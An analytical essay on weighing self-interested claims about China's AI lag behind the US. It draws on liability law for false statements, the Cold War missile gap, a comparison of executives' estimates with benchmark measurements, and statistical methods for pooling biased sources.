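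Agreement between speakers is most valuable as evidence when their interests are opposed. If one speaker wants the lag to look long, another wants it to look short, and both say six months, the true figure is probably close to six months. But nationality is a poor guide to whose interests are opposed. An American company arguing against new regulation and a Chinese company looking for customers may both want the lag to look short, in which case their agreement adds little.

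### What the law can punish

Speakers have a further reason to be careful if a false statement could lead to prosecution or a lawsuit. In the United States, the risk depends on where they speak and how they phrase the claim.

A witness who testifies to Congress under oath commits perjury, punishable by up to five years in prison, by wilfully stating something material that the witness does not believe. Committees don't put every witness under oath, but a separate law against false statements to the government can also apply to unsworn testimony. Apart from certain administrative matters, that law covers statements to Congress only when a committee or other congressional body is conducting an "investigation or review", and lawyers can argue over whether an ordinary hearing on a bill qualifies. Prosecutions under either law are rare. The Supreme Court also held in Bronston v. United States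 (1973) that a misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true.

A witness who says China is "about six months behind" therefore takes very little legal risk. A prosecutor would have to prove that the witness believed something else, which is hard when published estimates for a single model range from two to eight months. Denying that a company has a stronger unreleased model is much riskier, because a prosecutor could use the company's own records to prove the denial false.

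Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule in US securities law, prohibits false statements of material fact, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The person suing must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or, in most courts, was reckless about whether it was true.

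The standard is stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue the company over a material error in it without proving intent to deceive. A listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify its regular financial reports, and knowingly certifying a report that breaks the rules is a crime.

No general law prohibits lying to a journalist, but Rule 10b-5 can apply to an interview or a social media post if investors might rely on it. In 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Elon Musk over a tweet that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. Musk settled, but a jury later found him not liable in a separate lawsuit by investors. Officials and commentators who are not trying to influence a securities transaction rarely face this legal risk.

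Companies are harder to hold liable for opinions than for false statements of fact, because a speaker can sincerely hold an opinion that turns out to be wrong. In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), which concerned registration statements, the Supreme Court described three ways an opinion can still create liability: the speaker doesn't hold it, it contains a false statement of fact, or it omits facts about its basis and so misleads a reasonable investor. "We believe we are a year ahead" could be misleading in the third way if the company's only comparison showed a lead of two months. Courts also dismiss claims based on vague boasts such as "industry-leading", on the view that no reasonable investor relies on them.

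Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This protection doesn't apply to initial public offerings or to cases brought by the SEC.

This gives companies a reason to fill their filings with warnings. Lawyers would include a warning that Chinese competitors may overtake the company whether the danger was large or small, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, even though it looks like a statement against interest. A filing adds much more credibility to specific facts about the present or past, such as spending on computing, than to a forecast of how long a lead will last.

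### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The "missile gap" is a useful test of these ideas because interested parties argued over a rival's technology, and later evidence settled the argument. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October.

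In November 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who says there was no solid evidence for this number. Earlier assumptions had implied 500 Soviet bombers. When evidence from Soviet factories undermined the bomber forecast, Air Force analysts applied the same number to ICBMs.

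The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that mass production of ICBMs was under way. He had good reason to say so whether or not it was true. But *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the CIA, reports that a CIA paper from June 1959 accepted the claim as fact. The history puts the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at four in mid-1960 and still four a year later.

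American agencies disagreed widely about what was coming. The table gives their forecasts for mid-1963, when the actual number of launchers was 91.

| Date of estimate | CIA director or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | No separate figure | 250 |

The August 1960 figures also appear in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, a published version of the original estimate, so readers don't have to rely on the CIA's history for them.

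Each service's forecast matched its interest. The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force was its best argument. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, so a low estimate helped them. According to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy figures seriously, partly because of this interest. Naval intelligence also had a poor record, since its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

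Yet the Army and Navy estimates were the closest. Discounting an interested statement means treating it as weak evidence, not as evidence that the opposite is true. The Army's low number alone should have changed other estimates only slightly. Its argument deserved more attention, because anyone with access to the intelligence could assess it without trusting the Army. In its August 1960 dissent, the Army pointed out that much of the direct evidence "constitutes negative indications". That spring, analysts had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range.

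Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, made another useful argument, apparently without intending to. Convair made the American Atlas ICBM and stood to sell more of them if the Soviet threat looked large. In August 1958, Lanphier told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the agency was missing most Soviet missile tests. A committee investigated and found nothing to support this. But Lanphier also reasoned from Convair's experience that an ICBM needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. The CIA had counted six, so either the count or the forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960 had to be wrong. Lanphier blamed the count, but the CIA gradually concluded that the forecast was wrong.

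Statements by people with better knowledge did not settle the public argument. President Eisenhower had seen evidence from U-2 spy planes and a radar in Turkey, but couldn't mention either to Congress. When officials denied that there was a gap, Democratic senators thought the administration was only defending its record. Private knowledge adds weight to a statement only if listeners have reason to think the speaker has it.

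Better evidence began to arrive in August 1960, when an American satellite first returned usable photographs of the Soviet Union. By Bird and Bird's account, that one mission produced more than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had almost no ICBMs. Penkovsky was risking execution and had no obvious reason to play down the Soviet force, though a spy may tell his handlers what they want to hear. The CIA treated his report as tentative support for a low estimate.

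Photographs from June and July 1961 showed two ICBM complexes, and that September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The photographs were persuasive because the Air Force's forecast implied more complexes than the agencies had found. According to the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Air Force had forecast 200 launchers for mid-1961. At eight launchers per complex, the size the agencies assumed for new ones, that meant 25 complexes, of which roughly a dozen should have been visible. The agencies listed five confirmed or possible ones. The Air Force still dissented and estimated about 50 launchers.

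Sources with opposed interests can all be wrong in the same direction if they share the same evidence and assumptions, as the agencies did in this case. Even the Army and Navy forecast 50 launchers for mid-1961 in the August 1960 estimate, more than ten times the real number. All the agencies had seen continued tests of the first Soviet ICBM and assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely, but the missile was too cumbersome, and Soviet leaders had chosen to wait for a better one.

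Claims about the CIA's role in the affair also call for some caution, because much of the history comes from the agency itself. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, concedes that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. The CIA would be expected to write this whether or not the estimates caused the crisis.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

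Soviet missiles were secret, whereas anyone can download and test most of the leading Chinese models. Statements by interested parties therefore matter much less for estimating the gap between released models than they did for estimating the missile gap. The comparison fits unreleased models better, but while analysts can count missile launchers in a satellite photograph, they can't use one to tell how capable the models inside a data centre are.

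The interests were also simpler. The Air Force consistently gained from a large Soviet force, so listeners knew in which direction to correct its claims. An AI company's claims are harder to correct because its interest can change with its audience.

An AI claim may become testable within months, when the company releases the model behind it, whereas the missile dispute lasted four years. But the gap can change in those months, so the test may not show whether the claim was true when the speaker made it.

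The missile gap is famous because the estimates were so exaggerated, so it is a poor guide to how often people overstate a rival's strength. The Navy made the opposite error when it refused for a long time to believe in the Soviet atomic bomb. The missile gap is therefore no reason to assume that claims of a small American lead in AI are alarmist.

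## Executives' statements about the gap, compared with measurements

Since 2024, executives and officials have estimated China's lag at between zero and two years. Most of those who gave a number from 2025 onwards estimated a shorter lag than test scores from the same dates suggest, and most of the errors served the speaker's interests. But only nine of the statements considered here contain a usable number, which is too few to show that self-interest caused the errors.

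### Chip sellers

The best-known claim comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. On the investors' podcast BG2 in September 2025, he mocked the idea that China was two or three years behind, then said, "They're nanoseconds behind us. And so we've got to go compete" (Windows Central, *They're nanoseconds behind us*). Measured by scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the lag that day was between five and six months.

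It is unclear in which field Huang thought China was nanoseconds behind. PC Gamer took the remark to cover both AI technology and chipmaking, but including chipmaking fits badly with the rest of the interview. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Huang argues that customers would choose Nvidia even if rivals gave their chips away, because electricity is scarce and better chips earn more from each watt. He was talking mainly about chips designed by American companies such as Google, but he could hardly have been so confident if Chinese chips were almost as good as Nvidia's.

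Nvidia gains if Washington lets it sell to China, which provided about $17 billion, or 13%, of its revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. A small American lead helps its case, because the company can argue that export controls achieve little if Chinese developers are nearly level already, and that they leave the market to Huawei. In July 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on Chinese state television that China's AI would keep advancing without Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs (2025). In a later interview, which The Transcript Desk summarises in *Jensen Huang*, he argued that American chip policy risks conceding developers and technical standards to China.

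Huang's estimates changed quickly. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, then issued a statement the same day that returned to his earlier estimate of "nanoseconds" and said America had to win by racing ahead. On 3 December, in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he said the best American models were about six months ahead and that China was well ahead in open-source models. This last estimate is the most useful of the three because it gives a number and applies only to models. It was also the closest to the measurements, although it understated the lag by almost two months.

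Nvidia's securities filings are more cautious, but they are mainly about chips. They name Huawei as a competitor and include the routine warning that export controls could harm Nvidia's position and help foreign rivals. The figures are stronger evidence, but of Nvidia's financial stake in the argument rather than of how far behind China is. They include a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025, mostly for H20 chips that Nvidia could no longer sell to China.

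### Huang under oath

In December 2026, Congress questioned Huang about the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. His answers allow a rare comparison between an executive's sworn testimony and his statements elsewhere.

In 2025, when not under oath, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026 he told two House committees under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. He would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two days later he went further at a Senate hearing on export controls, saying he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026; transcript in Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate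 Banking Committee*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

Huang may have changed his answer because of recent smuggling cases rather than because he was under oath. American prosecutors had announced several since November 2025, including one worth $2.5 billion, which made a flat denial much harder to defend. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Huang said on BG2 that a gigawatt runs 400,000 to 500,000 chips, so that would be at least 600,000 to 750,000 chips.

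Testifying under oath also made Huang vaguer. He said he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the inquiry, or why the sales had stopped. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) contrasts these answers with his years of confident public statements. Wang's *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (2026) reports that a committee summary found apparent contradictions between Huang and Nvidia's general counsel. An oath prevents some false claims, but it does not necessarily elicit true ones, because a witness who fears prosecution can give vague answers.

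The committees have interests too, since their chairmen want Congress to pass export control legislation, and their staff chose which passages to publicise. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) mostly lists answers that embarrass Huang, but it also records him accepting the need for strong licensing rules on advanced chips. That goes against Nvidia's interest in selling freely, though few executives would deny the need for such rules before a congressional committee.

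### American developers

American AI companies can gain from a short lag when they lobby for lighter rules, faster permits or public investment, and from a long one when they talk to investors. In July 2026, Axios wrote that Kimi K3 put pressure on American companies' prices and enormous valuations.

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. On the ECI, V3 was at most six months behind, counting from the release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

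Most of the difference comes from the dates. Amodei counted from when Anthropic trained Sonnet, which outsiders didn't know, rather than from its release. Dating both models by their training is fair, but it also suited his argument that DeepSeek's progress was roughly what one should have expected and that the chip controls were still worth keeping. R1, which Amodei considered the less interesting of DeepSeek's two models from an engineering point of view, had a shorter lag of between one and just over four months.

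In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said DeepSeek showed that America's lead was not wide and was narrowing. The lag had peaked at 14 months in May 2024 and was three to six months when OpenAI wrote, so both parts of the claim were true, even though the claim also served OpenAI's interests. The same submission asked for federal rules that would spare developers from a patchwork of state laws, and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material.

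Two months later, on 8 May 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI described the US lead in two ways at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. He testified with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. In his opening statement, Altman said he was proud that America was leading in AI "so significantly", according to the transcript (Lima-Strong, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz later asked all four witnesses how close China was (Fox Business, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). Altman replied that the lead was hard to measure but was "not a huge amount of time" (Fortune, 2025).

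The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, since a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. But each suited its occasion, the first by celebrating American enterprise and the second by supporting what the witnesses had come to ask for. PBS reports that all four witnesses urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects and fundraising. Altman told the committee that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous".

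Su and Smith described the AI race in terms that fitted their own businesses. Su, whose company AMD sells chips abroad, said the United States was ahead but its leadership was "absolutely not guaranteed", and warned that if American technologies could not spread abroad, others would take their place. Smith, whose company Microsoft sells software and cloud services almost everywhere, said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely. Neither statement includes an estimate of how many months behind Chinese models were, and Smith's is more about the use of AI than its capability.

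Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on 20 January 2026 that Chinese models were six months behind, according to *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026). A few days earlier he had told CNBC that the gap might be a matter of months, but that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could push beyond the frontier. It is hard to tell which way Google's interests might bias his estimates, because it sells models in competition with Chinese developers but also designs its own AI chips and faces the same regulators as OpenAI.

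The size of Hassabis's error depends heavily on the day he spoke. On 20 January the best Chinese model still scored below OpenAI's o3, which was nine months old. A week later Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored higher than o3, and the lag fell to between 5.7 and 7.6 months. His estimate would have been almost exactly right at that point. It was also close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI had published on 2 January.

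Some later claims may repeat Epoch AI's average estimate. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that China was "generally considered to be about seven months behind". The phrase "generally considered" suggests that he was repeating someone else's figure. If that figure was Epoch AI's, treating his testimony as separate evidence would count the same estimate twice.

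### Officials who support chip sales

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in June 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind. He was arguing that overly strict export controls might backfire. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said only that America still had better models and chips, while China had other advantages, such as power generation.

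At the same forum that day, Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot". A week earlier, his administration had allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. Tuquero rated the claim half true because experts put the American lead in models at only a few months.

The two men supported selling more chips but described the lead in opposite terms. Either description can justify the policy, because a small lead suggests that controls have not held China back much, while a large one suggests that America can take the risk of selling. Knowing that officials favour chip sales therefore doesn't tell a listener whether to adjust their estimates up or down. Sacks's statements had to be read together with the argument he was making at the time.

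### Chinese developers and investors

Several of the frankest statements that the gap is large have come from China. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said on a podcast run by Norway's sovereign wealth fund that China was possibly two years behind. GPT-4 was then almost 13 months old and no Chinese model had matched it, so two years was probably too pessimistic. The admission did not help Alibaba's image as a developer, but Tsai blamed American chip restrictions for part of the problem, which made it less damaging.

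That July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He also said that Chinese developers might need about four times as much computing power for the same result, and that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. These statements do not show how far the best Chinese model lagged behind the best American one. His efficiency estimate is still useful, because he was well placed to know the figure and it made Chinese developers look weaker.

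Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Lin said that Alibaba was using most of its computing power to serve customers, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, warned at the same conference that the gap might be widening despite the success of Chinese open models.

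Tang's warning deserves particular weight because Z.ai had sold shares to the public in Hong Kong two days earlier, which gave Tang an obvious reason to sound confident. The scores also support the warning. Between late September 2025 and the day of the conference, the difference between the best American and Chinese models on the ECI grew from about five points to nine, and the lag grew from less than six months to about nine. The lag shrank again when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 later that month, after the conference.

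Both speakers may also have wanted more computing power, from their own companies or from the state. They were talking mainly to other Chinese researchers, and a research manager seeking a bigger budget might complain about scarce chips, as Lin did. This possible motive makes the admissions weaker evidence, but a speaker could ask for more resources without giving such poor odds of winning.

Chinese executives with products to sell estimated shorter lags. In March 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, a venture investor and the founder of 01.AI, told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind in everything, but was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. Lee's company was then selling business software built on DeepSeek's models. In June 2026 Chi Zhang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's business with financial companies, told a conference organised by the Hong Kong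 stock exchange that China was "100 days behind". Shen (2026) reports the remark in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* and notes that Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published it.

The same newspaper reported in July 2026 that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, linked the change to new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The lag on the ECI was then about five months. Alibaba owns the newspaper, but that may not explain the difference, because Axios, which Alibaba does not own, had described the gap in much the same way. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on."

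By late 2026, executives' tone had changed again. New American rules restricted Chinese access to chips and to data centres abroad, and Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Listed companies are reluctant to tell investors that they may grow more slowly, so the warnings are good evidence of a shortage. They are weaker evidence about models, which may not show the effects for a year or more.

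Exaggeration is also risky in share prospectuses, because Hong Kong law can make directors liable for false statements in them. Z.ai and MiniMax both issued prospectuses before going public in January 2026. The audited accounts are the most useful part for estimating the gap. A warning about American sanctions would be weaker evidence, because Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025 and would have had to disclose this whether or not the blacklisting had slowed its research.

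### Claims against measurements

The table compares each claim with the lag on the day the speaker made it, using the ECI scores from September 2026. The low end of each measured range counts the time since the first American model that China had not yet passed, and the high end counts the time since the last one it had. The difference is the midpoint of the claim minus the midpoint of the measured range, so a negative difference means the speaker understated the lag.

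| Date | Speaker | Claimed lag (months) | Lag that suited the speaker | Measured lag (months) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | Tsai, Alibaba | 24 | Short | About 13 | +11 |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | 7–10 | Long | At most 6 (V3 only) | At least +2.5 |
| Mar 2025 | OpenAI | "Not wide", narrowing | Short | 2.8–6.0, narrowing | Right direction |
| Mar 2025 | Lee, 01.AI | 3 | Short | 3.2–6.4 | −1.8 |
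| Jun 2025 | Sacks, White House | 3–6 | Short | 6.0–9.2 | −3.1 |
| Sep 2025 | Huang, Nvidia | About 0 | Short | 5.3–5.8 | −5.6 |
| Dec 2025 | Huang, Nvidia | 6 | Short | 7.6–8.1 | −1.9 |
| Jan 2026 | Tang, Z.ai | Perhaps widening | Short | 8.8–9.4, widening | Right direction |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis, Google | 6 | Unclear | 9.2–9.7 | −3.4 |
| Apr 2026 | Mahmood, think tank | 7 | Unclear | 4.9–6.3 | +1.4 |
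| Jun 2026 | Zhang, Alibaba | 3.3 | Short | 6.0–6.7 | −3.1 |

Seven of the nine numerical claims come from speakers whose interest seems clear, and all of those except Tsai's err in favor of that interest. Two of these six claims are Huang's, so it is fairer to count speakers, which gives five out of six. If each speaker were equally likely to err in either direction, at least five of the six would err in favor of their interest about one time in nine.

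That is weak evidence, and reclassifying one speaker makes it weaker. Anthropic also gains from a short lag, so one could list Amodei's interest as unclear. That would leave four of the five speakers fitting the pattern, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five. Deciding what suits a speaker after seeing the claim also makes it easy to find a pattern that isn't there.

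The size of each error also depends on the date used to measure the lag. The lag grows between Chinese releases, so a speaker who remembers it from the last big release will give a slightly low figure. Compared with the lag on the day DeepSeek released R1, Lee's three months was about right, Hassabis's figure was about one month too low instead of 3.4, and Huang's "nanoseconds" was still three and a half months too low.

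The choice of test can matter even more. Zhang's figure of 100 days is three months shorter than the lag on the ECI, less than a month shorter than Epoch AI's four-month average for open models, and almost five months shorter than CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It is unclear which of these measures, if any, Zhang had in mind.

The best-known statements are also likely to be more extreme than what executives usually say, because newspapers repeat a startling claim like "nanoseconds" and have less reason to repeat a dull, accurate answer. A fair test would need every statement that a fixed group of speakers made over several years, including the ones nobody quoted.

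### Errors without a motive

People with no stake in the answer also misjudge the gap. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Tuquero in January 2026 that a Chinese company typically matches the best new American model in six to 18 months. By September 2026, Chinese models had passed ten of the record-setting American models from September 2024 onwards. This took six months or more for seven of the ten, and no more than 9.4 months for any of them. Sheehan's lower limit was reasonable, but his upper limit was too high for recent models. The upper limit would have fitted GPT-4, which took between 14 and 18 months to match.

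Some of the disagreement comes from speakers answering different questions. Amodei compared training dates, Smith discussed adoption, and Liang discussed originality. Huang may have meant chips, models, or the whole industry. Treating these statements as estimates of one number makes the speakers look less accurate than they were.

Executives may also know about models that outsiders can't test. This could explain why an American executive would give a longer lag than the public scores indicate, but it is a poor explanation for the claims that were too short. If Hassabis had been thinking of Google's unreleased models, he should have given a longer lag than the ECI indicates, unless he also believed that Chinese companies were holding back better models of their own.

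Loose talk probably explains much of the difference between executives' statements and the measurements. "Six months" is a round number, and someone who says it in an interview may mean anything from four months to nine. That imprecision is enough to explain Huang's December estimate and nearly enough to explain Hassabis's. It does not explain "nanoseconds", which Huang repeated in a written statement six weeks after the podcast. By then the word was a slogan, and it is better evidence of what Nvidia wanted from Washington than of how good Chinese models were.

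## Combining the sources into one estimate

Averaging is the simplest way to combine conflicting estimates of China's lag. It works if each source's errors are random, but some sources seem to be consistently too high or too low, and some use the same test scores. Political scientists have the same problem with opinion polls, and part of their solution also works for estimating the lag.

### How to pool biased polls

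*Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Jackman, 2005) combines 66 polls by five organisations from the months before Australia's October 2004 federal election. If polls had no bias, combining them would only require deciding how much weight to give each. In one of the paper's examples, a poll of 1,400 people puts the governing Coalition at 53% and a poll of 2,500 puts it at 50%. Weighting each result by its precision (one divided by the square of its standard error) gives 51.1%, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, which is smaller than that of either poll.

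But 41% of the variation among the real polls came from differences between the organisations. Three of them interviewed people by telephone, one mostly face to face, and one polled volunteers online. Pollsters call the steady tendency of one organisation to read high or low its house effect. Jackman's model of a poll is:

poll result = true support that day + house effect + noise

The model also assumes that support on any day is close to support the day before, so each poll helps to estimate the days around it. For the AI gap, the equivalent is:

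reading = true lag + house effect + noise

A reading here is one source's estimate of how far one Chinese model trailed at its release.

### Two models read by three sources

CAISI, UK AISI and yaroslavvb have each given a lag for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. yaroslavvb calculated both lags from Artificial Analysis scores.

| Source | DeepSeek V4 Pro (months) | GLM-5.2 (months) | House effect (months) |
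|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis scores | 2.2 | 3.4 | −2.0 |
| CAISI, all domains | 8 | 6 | +2.2 |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 | −0.3 |
| Average | 5.1 | 4.5 | 0 |

CAISI's reading is 2.9 months above the average for V4 and 1.5 months above it for GLM-5.2. CAISI's house effect is the mean of those differences, 2.2 months. The same calculation gives the other two house effects.

The model predicts that CAISI would find a lag of 7.3 months for V4 (5.1 + 2.2), but CAISI found 8. The misses across all readings range from 0.2 to 0.9 months. Because the model estimates four quantities from only six readings, misses of that size imply noise of about 1.2 months in a typical reading. The 95% margin on each house effect is about 2.9 months either way, so none of the three is clearly different from zero. If all three sources tested five AI models instead of two, with the same noise,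 the margin would shrink to about one month.

A house effect may also reflect the subject an institute tests rather than a bias. UK AISI tested only cyber skills, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. On cyber skills alone, CAISI found the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2 as UK AISI did. The two-month difference between the institutes for GLM-5.2 therefore seems to come from what they tested rather than how they tested it. A better model would include a separate term for the subject, but six readings are too few to estimate one.

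House effects can change, too. Every polling organisation told Jackman that it had kept the same procedures throughout the campaign, but AI testers change theirs often. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 in October. By December, the company's comparison page for open-weight models, *开放权重模型比较*, showed 47 for it on version 5.0.2 of the same index. The score probably fell because the company had changed the tests. The house effect of −2.0 months comes from version 4.1, and nobody has estimated one for version 5.

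### Finding the true level

The three house effects add up to zero only because we constrain them to. If we add three months to both true lags and subtract three from every house effect, the model fits the readings exactly as well. The readings suggest that CAISI's lags run about four months longer than those from Artificial Analysis scores, but they can't show which source is closer to the truth.

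Jackman solved this problem with the election result. He fixed the last day of the model at the Coalition's actual share of the vote after preferences, 52.74%, which let him estimate each polling organisation's bias. Without such an anchor, he writes, "the model unravels". In a version written before the election, he had assumed that the polls were right on average, but four of the five organisations underestimated the Coalition, and the average error was 2.8 points. An analyst who trusted the average would have expected the Coalition to get about 49.9%, just short of a majority. The house effects in the table also depend on the assumption that the sources are right on average.

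No single event reveals the true size of the capability gap, but later evidence can partly check an estimate. The most useful evidence comes from tests on tasks written after developers finished the models, so that nobody could have trained on them. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported results from three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 represents the American frontier of June 2026, so K3.1 Pro was about four to five months behind on these tasks when Moonshot began selling it on 23 October.

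This result is also a small test of the house effects. Counted to the same date, Artificial Analysis scores put K3.1 Pro only 1.7 months behind. The house effects imply that UK AISI's lag should be 1.7 months longer than that. It was two to three months longer, so the house effects had the right direction and roughly the right size. The comparison is loose because the original house effects came from short cyber tasks and an older Artificial Analysis index.

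Retesting old models can settle specific disagreements between sources. CAISI matched V4 to GPT-5, while V4's Artificial Analysis scores matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is about six months newer than GPT-5. A tester could run all three models on tasks written after April 2026 and see which American model's performance is closer to V4's.

But the new tasks can't be too hard for the old models. yaroslavvb had to exclude Solar Mini because it scores higher on today's difficult tests than stronger open models from its own time, such as Mixtral 8x7B. Retesting also can't be delayed too long, because a company can withdraw a closed model, while anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it.

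The best evidence about unreleased models comes from specific dates, such as the day Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. Each date replaces a guess about how long American companies hold models back. But companies choose which dates to disclose, and they may disclose more about unusual models than ordinary ones.

### When several sources are really one

In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber skills. In December, EconoTimes wrote that Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached an American model's level within 93 days. The first figure comes from UK AISI and the second from Raschka, so an analyst who already has the originals should give the news reports no weight. The same applies when an executive or witness repeats Epoch AI's average of seven months. UK AISI and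 CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 produced one reading, although two governments took part.

Partial overlap between sources is harder to deal with. Artificial Analysis and CAISI have both used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields. If Chinese developers trained heavily on questions like these, both sources would tend to understate the lag.

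The effect of overlap is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose n readings have the same noise variance, σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent readings would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent readings the overlapping ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

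If the correlation between readings is 0.5, three readings are worth 1.5 independent ones and six are worth 1.7. Even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two, because the equivalent number of independent readings can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.2, six readings are worth three, and with a correlation of 1, any number of readings is worth one.

Here r is the correlation between the sources' errors. Agreement between sources doesn't establish that r is high, because two accurate sources will also agree. To measure r, an analyst would have to know the true lag for several models and check whether the sources missed in the same direction. For now, analysts have to estimate r by judgement, and the sources' shared benchmarks are a good reason to set it high.

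A new kind of test adds more evidence than another calculation from old scores. Three analysts who all use Artificial Analysis data might have errors correlated at 0.9, in which case their estimates would together count as 1.07 independent ones. Adding one source with unrelated errors would almost double the evidence.

Pooling sources is also risky when they share errors. Jackman points out that combining polls biased in the same direction increases confidence in a wrong answer.

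### Weighting experts by their record

House effects are useful for sources that publish repeatedly. For experts who give their opinion once, the best-known alternative is Roger Cooke's method from his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The method weights each expert by how well they answer other questions, called seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges their own uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into the bins about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst measures the mismatch between those expected shares, p, and the observed shares, s:

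I = Σ s ln(s / p)

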